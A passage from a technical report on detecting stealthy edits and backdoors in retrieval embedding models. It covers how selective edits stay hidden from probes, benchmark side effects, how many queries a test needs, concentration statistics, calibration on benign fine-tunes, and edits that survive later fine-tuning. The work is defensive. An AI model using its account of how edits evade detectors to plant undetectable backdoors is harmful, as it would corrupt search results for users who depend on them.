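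Real activations are not random directions. Queries about the same subject overlap more than unrelated ones, and a model may use far fewer directions than its vectors have entries. With 100 effective dimensions, an unrelated query would typically move by 0.036, about three times as much. The edit also changes document embeddings if the same model produces them, so the defender can use passages from their own collection as probes.

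Studies of language models support the idea that simple edits spread widely. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT act linearly on a model's internal features, so each edit affects the representation of every input. The effect on related inputs can be severe. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes small transformers that were trained on an artificial network of linked entities and reproduced the network's overall shape in their internal representations. Editing facts distorted the representations of other entities and sometimes destroyed that shape completely. The paper also reports similar distortions in Llama and Mamba language models after edits to facts about the days of the week.

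### Edits that respond only to similar inputs

The formula assumes that an edit acts on every input in proportion to its overlap with v. Some edits have an effect only when an input resembles the target closely enough, and for these δ can be small at any threshold. Sutton and colleagues prove that the selectivity of such an edit depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's features, which measures how well random inputs can be told apart. For the features x and y of two random prompts, they define it as

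$$n=-1-\log_2 P\big(\langle x-y,\;y\rangle\ge t\big)$$

where t depends on how close a resemblance the edit requires. If the features are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball and t is zero, n equals d. The probability that a random prompt sets off the edit is then at most

$$2^{-(1+n)/2}$$

so every two extra dimensions halve the bound. An intrinsic dimension of 20 gives a δ of at most 0.0007, and a defender who depends on setting off the edit needs at least 4,300 random probes for a 95% chance of doing so. With a dimension of 40, the minimum is about 4.4 million.

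Sutton and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, with 1,000 edits from each of two sets of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, practically no other prompt from the same set triggered an edit. Edits in early layers were less selective, as the theorem predicts, because the intrinsic dimension is lower there. The intrinsic dimension was usually much lower than the number of entries in the feature vectors.

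Even these selective edits slightly changed the models' output on other prompts. In later layers, most of the change came from losing the weights that the edit overwrote. This loss can affect ordinary inputs, so an FP32 comparison might detect the edit even if no probe triggers it. Nobody has tested this on an embedding model or measured such a model's intrinsic dimension in this sense.

The theorem also concerns prompts drawn at random from a broad distribution. Paraphrases of one question have similar features, so their intrinsic dimension is low and the bound gives little information about them.

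*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) studies edits that make an image classifier give one input a chosen label. It considers a defender who always checks the same secret set of M inputs. Previous work had guaranteed the attacker a probability of at least 1 − M/2ⁿ of leaving the outputs on all M inputs unchanged, where n is the number of feature dimensions. With 20 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that probability is at least 99.9%. The paper proves that it can come arbitrarily close to 1 for any fixed M and n.

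The proof requires the attacker to find an input whose features lie almost exactly at a chosen point. That is far harder with text, which an attacker can't adjust continuously, and harder still if the input must be a query that ordinary people type. The result is a good reason not to rely on one small validation set, but it doesn't show that edits to real queries can be this selective.

### Side effects on search benchmarks

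Dai and colleagues measured how edits affected ordinary search on BEIR, a collection of retrieval benchmarks, using several standard scores. Recall@100 is the share of relevant documents that reach the top 100. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) weights relevant documents more heavily the nearer they are to the top. The table gives the changes for Contriever, in percentage points, after edits for one and for 25 target queries.

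| Benchmark | nDCG, 1 query | nDCG, 25 queries | MRR, 1 query | MRR, 25 queries | Recall, 1 query | Recall, 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −0.23 | −1.36 | −0.09 | −1.65 | −1.13 | −3.61 |
| HotpotQA | −0.26 | −4.64 | −0.32 | −5.15 | −0.39 | −3.25 |
| MS MARCO | −0.37 | −2.62 | −0.13 | −1.65 | −0.12 | −3.40 |

Targeting one query lowered nearly every score by less than a point, and targeting 25 lowered scores by up to about five points. Roughly, if 25 edits of equal size pushed other queries in unrelated directions, the combined shift would be about five times that of one edit, and if they all pushed the same way, it would be 25 times as large. The nDCG losses grew by factors of about 6, 18 and 7. Scores don't fall in strict proportion to the shift, but the factor of 18 on HotpotQA suggests that the edits partly reinforced one another.

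How much an edit affects other queries also depends on the model. One edit lowered each Natural Questions score of SimCSE, another embedding model, by less than 0.3 points. An edit of the same kind lowered the scores of GTE, a third model, by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

A cruder method affects other queries far more. Dai and colleagues trained Contriever directly to retrieve the attacker's passage for the target query, and reported that recall on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, fell by 77%. They call this a relative change, but their other entries match differences in percentage points, so recall probably fell from 93.6% to about 16.5%. It fell by at least 32 points on all seven benchmarks they compared. Almost any ordinary probe would expose such a model, as the optimistic view predicts.

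An attack can also raise a score. A model altered by TrojanRAG, an earlier attack, gained 7.2 points of nDCG on Natural Questions while losing 4.2 on HotpotQA and 3.5 on MS MARCO. A defender who looks only for falling scores would miss the gain.

### How many queries would expose the drop on FEVER

Dai and colleagues describe the differences after a single edit as within 1%, but their full results include larger ones. On FEVER, where the system retrieves Wikipedia evidence for factual claims, nDCG fell from 70.4 to 68.9, mean average precision (MAP, another ranking score) from 62.3 to 60.5, and MRR from 66.0 to 64.0. On TREC-COVID, a set of 50 questions about the pandemic, MRR rose by 2.8 points. With so few queries, three relevant documents moving from second place to first would be enough to cause a rise of that size.

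The average reciprocal rank on FEVER fell by 0.020. A single claim's reciprocal rank can fall by at most 1, so the ranking changed for at least 2% of the claims. A defender who compares the two models' rankings therefore needs at most 149 random claims for a 95% chance of including one that changed. The edit did not target these claims, so it spread far more than the pessimistic view assumes. The drop also occurred in the model whose singular values had seemed unaffected.

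Showing that the average score has fallen takes more queries. For a paired test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the average drop and σ is the standard deviation of the per-query differences. Dai and colleagues don't report σ, so it has to come from elsewhere. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) reports how adding generated text to 6,980 MS MARCO queries affected their reciprocal ranks. About 19% of the queries gained 0.33 on average, 24% lost 0.35 and the rest stayed the same. These figures imply a mean change of −0.022, close to the FEVER drop, and a standard deviation of at least 0.224.

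| Assumed standard deviation | Claims needed for the 2.0-point MRR drop | Claims needed for the 1.5-point nDCG drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 200 | about 350 |
| 0.224 | about 1,000 | about 1,750 |
| 0.3 | about 1,800 | about 3,100 |

The first row is realistic if the edit's effects are almost all harmful. For example, if 4% of the claims each lost 0.5 and none gained, the standard deviation would be 0.098. The second row fits an edit that hurts slightly more claims than it helps. BEIR's FEVER test set has 6,666 claims, which is enough for any row.

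Comparisons of other search systems give numbers of the same order. In *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026), the median number of queries needed to distinguish two ranking systems with 80% power was between 475 and 750 for versions of nDCG and 1,000 for MAP. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) found that differences in reciprocal rank had two to four times the standard deviation of differences in most other scores. Halving that standard deviation cuts the number of queries needed to a quarter. But reciprocal rank and average precision are equal when a query has only one relevant document, as most FEVER claims do, so switching to MAP would help little here.

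The defender also doesn't know in advance which benchmark will reveal the edit. FEVER stands out among 13 benchmarks, and a defender who tests all of them should lower the false-alarm rate for each to about 0.4%. For the MRR drop in the middle row, this raises the number of claims needed from about 1,000 to about 1,750. Without pairing, the defender might need as many as 8,900 claims per model, more than FEVER contains.

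### Averages that hide changes in both directions

Liu and colleagues report much smaller side effects, even though each of their edits covered 100 target queries. Their measure, ΔNT@5, is the absolute change caused by the edit in the average number of relevant passages that reach the top five for a separate set of non-target queries. They also measured ΔNT@5 for LoRA fine-tunes they trained for the same attack.

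| Model | Question set | ΔNT@5, targeted edit | ΔNT@5, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | HotpotQA | 0.0024 | 0.0340 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | MS MARCO | 0.0209 | 0.1505 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Natural Questions | 0.0024 | 0.0631 |
| BGE-M3 | HotpotQA | 0.0059 | 0.0782 |
| BGE-M3 | MS MARCO | 0.0170 | 0.4273 |
| BGE-M3 | Natural Questions | 0.0201 | 0.4437 |

The edits moved the average 7 to 26 times less than LoRA did. On Natural Questions with Qwen, the edit moved it even less than an attack that altered only documents and not the model, which moved it by 0.0039.

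But ΔNT@5 is a difference of averages, so gains and losses cancel. If 50 of 1,000 queries lost a relevant passage and 48 others gained one, ΔNT@5 would be 0.002 even though the results had changed for 98 queries. In the query-expansion experiment, the average reciprocal rank fell by only 0.022, but the score changed for 44% of the queries. ΔNT@5 also stays the same when the top five passages are reordered or one irrelevant passage replaces another. A low value is therefore weak evidence that the edit didn't affect other queries.

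ΔNT@5 gives a minimum for the share of queries an edit affects. One query's count can change by at most five, so a ΔNT@5 of 0.0201 means that the edit to BGE-M3 changed the results for at least 0.4% of the Natural Questions queries. A comparison of the two models' top five results would then need at most 744 random queries for a 95% chance of finding a change. For the smallest ΔNT@5, 0.0024, the limit is about 6,200 queries. The number needed could be much lower in both cases.

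An edited language model's outputs can change much more than its average scores suggest. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and then asked it about other facts. On one dataset, the two usual scores for unrelated knowledge moved by about two points each, one up and one down, but the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only 76.8% of the questions. On a second dataset, the usual scores rose, but fewer than half of the top tokens matched those from before the edits.

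Liu, Xu and colleagues also compared ten editing methods. Eight succeeded on more than 95% of the edits in the first dataset and preserved between 61% and 77% of the top tokens on other questions. The method that preserved the most top tokens, 98%, succeeded on only 18% of its edits. These figures come from 2,000 simultaneous edits to a text generator, so they are weak evidence of how far a single edit to an embedding model spreads. They do show that benchmark scores can stay stable even when a model's outputs change widely.

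A better measure for a defender is the share of queries whose results changed, for better or worse. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced such a measure for compressed language models, called "flips", which is the share of answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In search, the defender can count every query whose top five passages changed, without knowing which passages are relevant.

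Counting flips still misses movements too small to change a result. For compressed language models, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the flip rate was roughly equal to the total variation distance between the models' output distributions. Neither retriever study gives a similar way to convert changed search results into vector movement, or reports how far the vectors of non-target queries moved. The first rows of the threshold table, where the optimistic view is strongest, are therefore still predictions.

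### Paraphrases and the neighborhood of a target query

The clearest evidence of spread comes from a paraphrase test by Dai and colleagues. Rewordings of the target query retrieved the attacker's passage over 99% of the time, compared with 100% for the original wording. The passage was unrelated to the queries' subject, so ordinary similarity can't explain this.

This spread is consistent with the algebra, since a paraphrase's internal vectors overlap strongly with the target's. The edit affects a neighborhood of queries around the target, and δ is the share of the probe distribution that falls inside it. Suppose a log of one million different queries contains one target query and 199 rewordings of it. Counting only the exact target gives a δ of 0.000001, and the defender needs about three million random probes for a 95% chance of a hit. Counting the rewordings as well raises δ to 0.0002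 and lowers the requirement to about 15,000 probes.

The gain depends on how many rewordings of a question the log contains. A question that thousands of people ask in different words has many, while a rare question about an obscure product may have none.

Nobody has measured how similar a query must be to the target query for the edit to affect it. The paraphrases kept the target query's meaning, and the benchmark queries were mostly unrelated to it. Questions about the same subject with different answers fall between these two groups. For example, a query might ask about a drug's dose when the target query asks about its side effects. If embeddings move gradually less as queries become less similar to the target, as they do for a linear edit, the embeddings of these questions should move more than those of unrelated ones, even if their search results stay the same.

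In an otherwise unchanged model, such a gradient would help the defender find the target. They could start with a few thousand varied queries, pick those whose embeddings moved furthest, and write new probes on the same subjects. If the new probes moved further still, the defender would be getting closer. An edit that affects only queries above a certain similarity to the target would give no such gradient, so the defender would have to find an affected query by chance or by guessing the subject.

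## Whether an edit can be told from benign fine-tuning

Following the gradient toward a target query works only if the edit is the only change. Benign fine-tuning moves nearly every query's embedding, so the defender has to work out which movements, if any, come from an edit. Nobody appears to have tested a method for this on edited embedding models. The closest work is on language models and image classifiers.

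### A null hypothesis that allows some change

Chauvin and colleagues write the usual null hypothesis as θ₀ = θ₁, meaning that the model's weights are the same at two checks. Every fine-tune changes the weights and therefore violates this hypothesis.

The defender therefore needs a wider, composite null hypothesis, which covers many possible models. The simplest kind covers every model within a certain distance of the reference. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) gives the general form, known as tolerant testing:

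$$H_0:\ d(P,P_0)\le\varepsilon_0\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ d(P,P_0)\ge\varepsilon_1$$

Here P₀ is the reference distribution, P is the one under test, and d is a distance between them. The test should rarely raise an alarm when d(P, P₀) is below ε₀ and usually raise one when it is above ε₁. Either result is acceptable between the two thresholds.

A tolerant test passes a model whenever the evidence against it is weak, so a defender who sends too few probes will pass almost any model. Equivalence testing, which drug researchers use to show that two drugs have similar effects, starts instead from the null hypothesis that the two distributions differ by more than a set margin. The defender clears the model only after rejecting that hypothesis, so the error rate fixed in advance is the probability of wrongly clearing a model that differs too much. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) adapts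 this method to the MMD. Equivalence testing suits a cautious defender better, but the result still depends on how far apart the two models are overall.

### Testing by betting

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built a test that tolerates small differences between two models and can run for as long as the tester likes. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each prompt that the models behave differently. If the models are close enough, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence that they differ by more than the test tolerates.

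For each prompt, both models write an answer, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Call the reference model's score b and the suspect model's score b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, tries to give higher values to the reference model's scores than to the suspect's. The wealth then changes by

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

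where ε is the tolerance. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

Dividing by e^ε makes the test tolerant. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality.

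Suppose every prompt gives a difference of 0.05. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by 5% per prompt and passes 20 after 62 prompts. With a tolerance ε of 0.03, it passes 20 after 160 prompts. With ε at 0.06, the wealth shrinks and never triggers the alarm.

Because the guarantee covers the whole run, the tester can look at the result after every prompt and stop at any time. An ordinary test used this way can exceed its stated false-alarm rate. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test repeated after every observation raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. Anyone who repeats an ordinary test on a remote embedding service every hour faces the same problem.

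Richter and colleagues first ran their test with a tolerance of zero. They fine-tuned three language models to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each, and compared the toxicity of each version's answers with that of the original model's. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. These are good results, but with zero tolerance the test checks only whether anything has changed.

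The trials with a positive tolerance are closer to the defender's problem. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. When they set the tolerance, ε, to 0.0038, the distance that results from changing only the settings for sampling words, the test flagged all five models every time. At larger tolerances, the models began to pass. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the furthest of the five from the original, and further than a model deliberately trained to refuse fewer requests. The alarm was justified because toxicity had risen, but a defender could not infer the trainer's intent from the distance.

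Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed for very isolated changes such as backdoors. This limitation follows from their definitions, which keep the network's values between −1/2 and 1/2, so a change that affects a share δ of the prompts can't produce a distance greater than δ. If δ is 0.0001, the distance is less than 1/38 of the smallest positive tolerance they tried. With a tolerance wide enough to allow for different sampling settings, the test would therefore miss the edit, however many prompts the defender sent.

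### Why a threshold on size fails

The same thing happens with embeddings. Suppose a defender sends 10,000 probes to two models. The first contains an edit that moves ten probes by 0.358, as in the retrieval example, and the rest by 0.001. The second is a harmless fine-tune that moves half the probes by 0.2 and half by 0.3.

The average distance is 0.0014 for the edited model and 0.25 for the harmless fine-tuned one, so no threshold on the average flags only the edited model. A threshold of 0.001 flags both models, 0.1 flags only the fine-tuned one, and 0.3 flags neither.

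The apparent size of a change also depends on how the defender measures it. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared 23 language models with versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. Raju's measure, which checks whether pairs of texts keep the same similarity ranking, showed that the training had changed the models' geometry by 25.1% on average. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard similarity measure, showed a change of 12.9%. For the Llama models, the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%, so a 20% threshold would flag them only under Raju's measure.

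Raju also counted alarms after small changes that lowered a model's accuracy by less than 1%. Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after rotating one model's embeddings to fit the other's as closely as possible, raised an alarm in 44% of these cases. The other two measures did so in 7.3%. Switching to either of them would reduce false alarms but wouldn't make a ten-query edit look any larger.

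### Measuring the shape of the change

The two invented models differ much more clearly in how the movement is spread across the probes. The fine-tune moves every probe a moderate distance, while the edit moves a few probes far and the rest hardly at all. A simple concentration statistic captures this:

$$C=\frac{\text{sum of the largest 1\% of the distances}}{\text{sum of all the distances}}$$

If every probe moves equally far, C is 1%. If only the top 1% of probes move, it is 100%.

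For the edited model, the 100 largest distances are ten of 0.358 and 90 of 0.001, which add up to 3.67. All 10,000 distances add up to 13.57, so C is 27%. For the fine-tuned model, the 100 largest add up to 30 and the total is 2,500, so C is 1.2%. A threshold of 5% separates the two correctly.

A model that has been both fine-tuned and edited is the harder case. Suppose fine-tuning moves a set of probes by 0.2, and the edit moves ten of them another 0.358 at right angles to that movement. Each of the ten ends up 0.41 from where it started.

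| Invented model | Average distance | Top 1% share (C) | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 0.0014 | 27% | 0.358 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.25 | 1.20% | 0.300 |
| Fine-tuned and edited | 0.25 | 1.24% | 0.410 |

The fine-tuning almost completely hides the edit from the concentration statistic. The largest distance still reveals it, but only because no other probe in this example moves more than 0.3. Distances in a real fine-tune aren't capped this way, and a few harmless probes may well move by 0.41. Higher criticism has the same problem, since using it requires knowing how often harmless movements reach that size.

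Evidence from language models gives some support to the right angle in this example. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of three models after editing, after fine-tuning and after both. Fine-tuning changed the activations much more than editing did in every layer, and the two changes were nearly perpendicular. These results are averaged over prompts about the edited facts and prompts about other things, so they confirm that edits are small but not that they are concentrated on a few inputs.

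### Subtracting the movement that probes share

A defender can make the edit stand out more by first removing the movement the probes share. *Query Drift Compensation* (2025) suggests that estimating this shared movement may be useful. It covers search systems whose embedding model keeps learning new tasks while the stored document vectors stay the same. To keep queries compatible with those vectors, the method estimates how far training has shifted queries and subtracts that shift from each new query. Using 20 separate shifts for different regions of the embedding space, instead of one for all queries, improved search results by at most 0.7%, and on one benchmark not at all.

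This evidence is indirect because the paper measures search quality, not how much of each query's movement is shared. But if one shift works nearly as well as 20, a defender can reasonably start by subtracting the average movement from every probe.

Suppose fine-tuning moves each probe by 0.25, combining a shared shift of 0.24 with an individual movement of 0.07 perpendicular to it. An edit that moves a target query by a further 0.358, perpendicular to both, brings its total movement to 0.437, or 1.7 times that of an ordinary probe. After the defender subtracts the shared shift, the ordinary probes have 0.07 of movement left and the target query has 0.365, more than five times as much.

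The defender could make a finer correction by comparing each probe's movement with that of its nearest neighbors, which would remove shifts that affect only one subject. But the edit also moves rewordings of the target query, so if the neighbors are mostly rewordings, they have all moved together and the correction subtracts the edit along with the fine-tuning.

### Narrow fine-tuning is also concentrated

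So far, the benign fine-tune has moved every probe by a similar amount. Fine-tuning for a specialist field might move some probes more than others, but few studies have measured this directly. Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *ChEmbed*. They adapted an open embedding model to chemistry with about 1.7 million pairs of questions and passages, then used the original and fine-tuned models to embed 800 passages from chemistry preprints and 800 encyclopedia passages about chemistry.

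The training spread the vectors out. The average cosine similarity between two preprint passages fell from 0.570 to 0.030, and between two encyclopedia passages from 0.517 to 0.163. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues don't report how far individual vectors moved, but these figures imply a minimum for the average distance. For unit vectors, the average similarity is almost exactly the squared length of the average vector. The preprints' average vector therefore shrank from a length of about 0.755 to about 0.177. It moved by at least 0.578, so the individual preprint vectors moved at least that far on average. For the encyclopedia passages, the minimum is 0.314.

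Both figures are far above the 0.139 needed to change the top result in BAAI's example, so a benign fine-tune can move a typical passage further than an edit has to move its target query.

The passages' neighborhoods also changed a great deal. Only 35.4% of the preprint passages' ten nearest neighbors before training were still among the ten nearest afterward, compared with 42.7% for the encyclopedia passages. With 50 neighbors, the two groups were nearly equal, at 44.0% and 43.9%. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues conclude that the specialization is a matter of degree and is not confined to the chemical literature, as the concentration statistic requires.

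However, both groups of passages are about chemistry, so the comparison leaves open how far texts on other subjects moved. That matters a lot. Suppose that 1% of a defender's probes concern chemistry and each of them moves by 0.58:

| Distance moved by the other 99% of probes | Top 1% share (C) |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 37% |

In the last row, a harmless chemistry model looks more concentrated than the invented edited model, whose share was 27%.

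Evidence from other models makes it likely that the effects of benign fine-tuning are somewhat concentrated. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracked a language model's internal representations of people and things that were not in the training data. These representations moved relative to one another rather than all drifting together, which the paper interprets as localized interference. It also cites a finding that forgetting in classifiers is concentrated among classes with similar meanings. In *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026), fine-tuning an embedding model on one set of questions greatly improved its results on that task and hardly changed its scores on a broad benchmark. But stable scores don't rule out large movements, since rotating every vector the same way would change no score.

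Some developers deliberately concentrate the change. *DEPT* (2026) describes a way to train a search model that improves query embeddings while keeping document embeddings close to their old positions, so that nobody has to embed the whole collection again. If a defender's probes are 99% documents and 1% queries, C will be very high for a model trained this way. Computing C separately for queries and documents avoids this false alarm.

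Vocabulary changes are harder to account for. One version of ChEmbed also adds a separate token for each of 900 chemical terms. If a developer trained only the vectors for those new tokens, only the embeddings of texts containing those terms would change, and the change would be as concentrated as one from a targeted edit.

A high concentration is therefore a reason to read the probes that moved most. If a model is described as being for chemistry and these probes are chemical names that now retrieve better papers, the change has a benign explanation, but that explanation would not cover ten questions about one company's product. An edit is much harder to detect when its target lies within the stated specialty, because the defender expects those queries to move, and only the retrieved documents can then reveal the edit.

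### Learning what benign models look like

A defender can measure how harmless training changes a model by training harmless models. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority secretly hires a company to train a model. The authority supplies the data, knows the training procedure, and wants to find out whether the company has added a backdoor that makes the model give a whole category of ordinary images, such as fruit, a label of the attacker's choice, such as "horse".

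The authority first trains 14 clean models, which differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data, and 14 models with backdoors of its own. It then measures the distance from the suspect model to each clean model and takes the median. A suspect whose median exceeds a threshold counts as backdoored. The authority sets the threshold where it best separates the two groups in its own pool, as measured by Youden's J:

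$$J=\text{share of backdoored models flagged}+\text{share of clean models passed}-1$$

A perfect test scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

Berta and colleagues tried many ways to measure the distance. The most reliable was the standard deviation of the image-by-image differences between the two models' outputs. This measure is sensitive to shape, since it is large when a few images differ much more than the others. It wouldn't be enough for the two invented embedding models, where it is lower for the edited one (0.011) than for the fine-tuned one (0.05). It works for Berta and colleagues because their clean models all follow the same training procedure.

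Each of the 28 models was tested against a threshold set with the other 27. With ordinary test images, J was 0.86 on both main datasets, with 26 of the 28 models classified correctly. J rose to 1 on both when the training procedure included a moderate amount of adversarial training, which makes a classifier resistant to small changes in its input. Even a perfect score on 28 models is limited evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for J extends down to 0.80.

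The method can also generate its own test images. For each label, an optimizer searches for images that the suspect model confidently assigns to that label but whose internal features differ from those of real examples. On a model that had learned to label fruit as horses, the search produced images that looked like fruit. But on a face recognition task, the generated images were almost useless, with a J of 0.07, compared with 0.71 for the original training images.

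Generated images exposed backdoors better than ordinary images did when a company knew the method and trained its backdoored model to resemble a clean one. Berta and colleagues tested 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, 15 of which came from such a company. With thresholds set on pools of 28 models, J was 0.68 for generated images and 0.39 for ordinary ones. With a pool of 180 models, J rose only to 0.72 and 0.48. Berta and colleagues warn that a better way to evade detection could exist.

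For embedding models, the closest equivalent would be to repeat the developer's fine-tuning. If the developer has published the training data and settings, a defender can train several clean copies from BAAI's official weights and measure how far the suspect is from them on each probe. Changes caused by the training would appear in all the copies, but those caused by an edit would appear only in the suspect.

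The defender still has to allow for chance in such a comparison. With 14 clean copies, a harmless suspect has a 1 in 15 chance of being the most extreme of the 15 models on any given probe, so this would happen on about 667 of 10,000 probes. The defender would therefore have to look for probes on which the suspect falls far outside the copies' range.

The larger obstacle is that many developers don't publish their data. Berta and colleagues say their framework can't test services based on private data, because nobody else could train the clean models. It also takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse the pool of clean models as long as the task stays secret. The framework can also flag a company that only trained for too few rounds or ignored the instructions. Berta and colleagues consider that useful, since the customer has been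 cheated either way, but it is a false alarm for a defender looking for an edit.

### How many benign models a threshold needs

When the training data are private, the defender can calibrate on fine-tunes that other people have published. The simplest rule is to compute a score, such as C, for each of n benign models and flag a suspect that scores higher than all of them. If the suspect is also benign and comes from the same population, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. The probability of a false alarm is then

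$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

so a 5% rate takes 19 benign models and a 1% rate takes 99. This is the idea behind conformal testing, which *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses to find poisoned pairs of images and captions. *RPP* (2026), another filter for training data, has a similar guarantee: its false-alarm rate is at most the chosen rate plus 1/(n + 1). Both calibrate on single data samples, which are plentiful. Here every calibration point is a whole model.

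The 1/(n + 1) rule gives the average false-alarm rate over all the pools the defender might have collected. A particular pool may contain no unusual models, which makes the threshold too low and the true false-alarm rate higher than this average. The table also gives the rate that the defender can be 95% sure of not exceeding.

| Benign models | Average false-alarm rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
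|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 14 | 6.7% | 19% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

Published detectors are often calibrated on very few clean models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used 30 poisoned LoRA adapters and four clean ones, and set the detector's threshold just high enough to flag none of the four. The next clean adapter would have a 20% chance of being flagged, according to the first row of the table.

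Screening many models requires a much lower false-alarm rate. Suppose that one of BGE-M3's 544 fine-tunes contains an edit, and that a test detects it 90% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate. The defender can expect about five false alarms, so an alarm would be correct only about 14% of the time. To expect no more than one false alarm in 544 benign models, the defender would need another 543 benign models to calibrate the test, which is about as many BGE-M3 fine-tunes as Hugging Face lists.

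The calculation also assumes that the suspect resembles the benign models in every way that affects its score. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows how easily this assumption fails. The paper's clean comparison models had all been trained in the same way. Two new clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights), scored 5% to 6% above the threshold.

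The remedy was to rescale each model's weight changes to a typical size before comparing them, which removes differences in size but keeps differences in shape. The detector then flagged none of six clean models, down from two, and still caught all 50 backdoored ones. A defender who compares embeddings could similarly divide each probe's distance by the model's median distance.

Rescaling can't correct for every difference between fine-tunes. A pool of mostly Korean models is a poor guide to how a chemistry model behaves, and a separate pool for each specialty would be much smaller. Models from one developer often share data and settings, so ten of them may provide little more information than one. The defender also can't be sure that every model in the pool is harmless. If one contains an edit and has the highest score, it sets the threshold, and any edit with a lower score will pass.

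### Edits that survive later fine-tuning

A model can easily contain both an edit and benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove an edit. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their edited versions of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with LoRA on ordinary pairs of queries and passages, leaving out the 100 target queries. They chose the final version by its performance on benign data, as an honest developer would. The table shows how many of the attacker's passages, out of five, reached the top five results on average.

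| Question set | Original model | After the edit | After fine-tuning | Share of the gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.93 | 4.80 | 94.3% |
| MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.84 | 4.29 | 81.5% |
| HotpotQA | 4.72 | 5.00 | 4.96 | 85.7% |

The HotpotQA percentage means little because the edit initially gained only 0.28 of a passage. The other two percentages are strong evidence that an edit can survive this kind of fine-tuning. A developer who unknowingly starts from an edited model could, in good faith, publish a fine-tuned model that still retrieves the attacker's passages, so the defender can't rely on the developer's good reputation.

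Edits to language models are less durable. Cheng and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method, and found that fine-tuning weakened most edits, by widely varying amounts. After 100 edits with MEMIT, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 86% to 23% in Llama 2 but only from 99% to 98% in GPT-J. LoRA lowered it to 76% in Llama 2 and 89% in GPT-J. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that GPT-2 XL kept edited facts less well than facts learned in its original training. Liu and colleagues tried only LoRA on one embedding model, so full fine-tuning might remove more of their edits.

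A defender might therefore fine-tune a suspect model as a precaution. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, with 100 edits to Llama 2, training all the layers left the edits' success rate at 98%, while training only the edited layers lowered it to 66%. But training only those layers requires knowing which ones were edited, and it lowered the model's score on the new task from 82% to 65%. Removing an edit also may not restore the original behavior. In one example, an edit had changed an answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

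Cheng and colleagues found that the edits that survived fine-tuning had changed the model's activations more than those it erased. If the same is true of embedding models, an edit strong enough to last through a developer's fine-tuning also tends to leave a larger change for a paired comparison to find. If the version that the developer started from is still available, a defender can compare it with BAAI's original and see the edit without the changes from fine-tuning.

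## What representation-similarity measures register

If the version the developer started from is no longer available, the defender has to separate an edit from the fine-tuning by calculation. The common representation-similarity measures can help because they are unaffected by changes that alter every embedding in the same way, but they are much more useful when the defender keeps a separate result for each probe. They normally compare two models' embeddings of the same probes and give one score for how alike the geometry is. That score is effectively an average over the probes, so an edit to one query barely changes it.

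### What CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbor overlap compare

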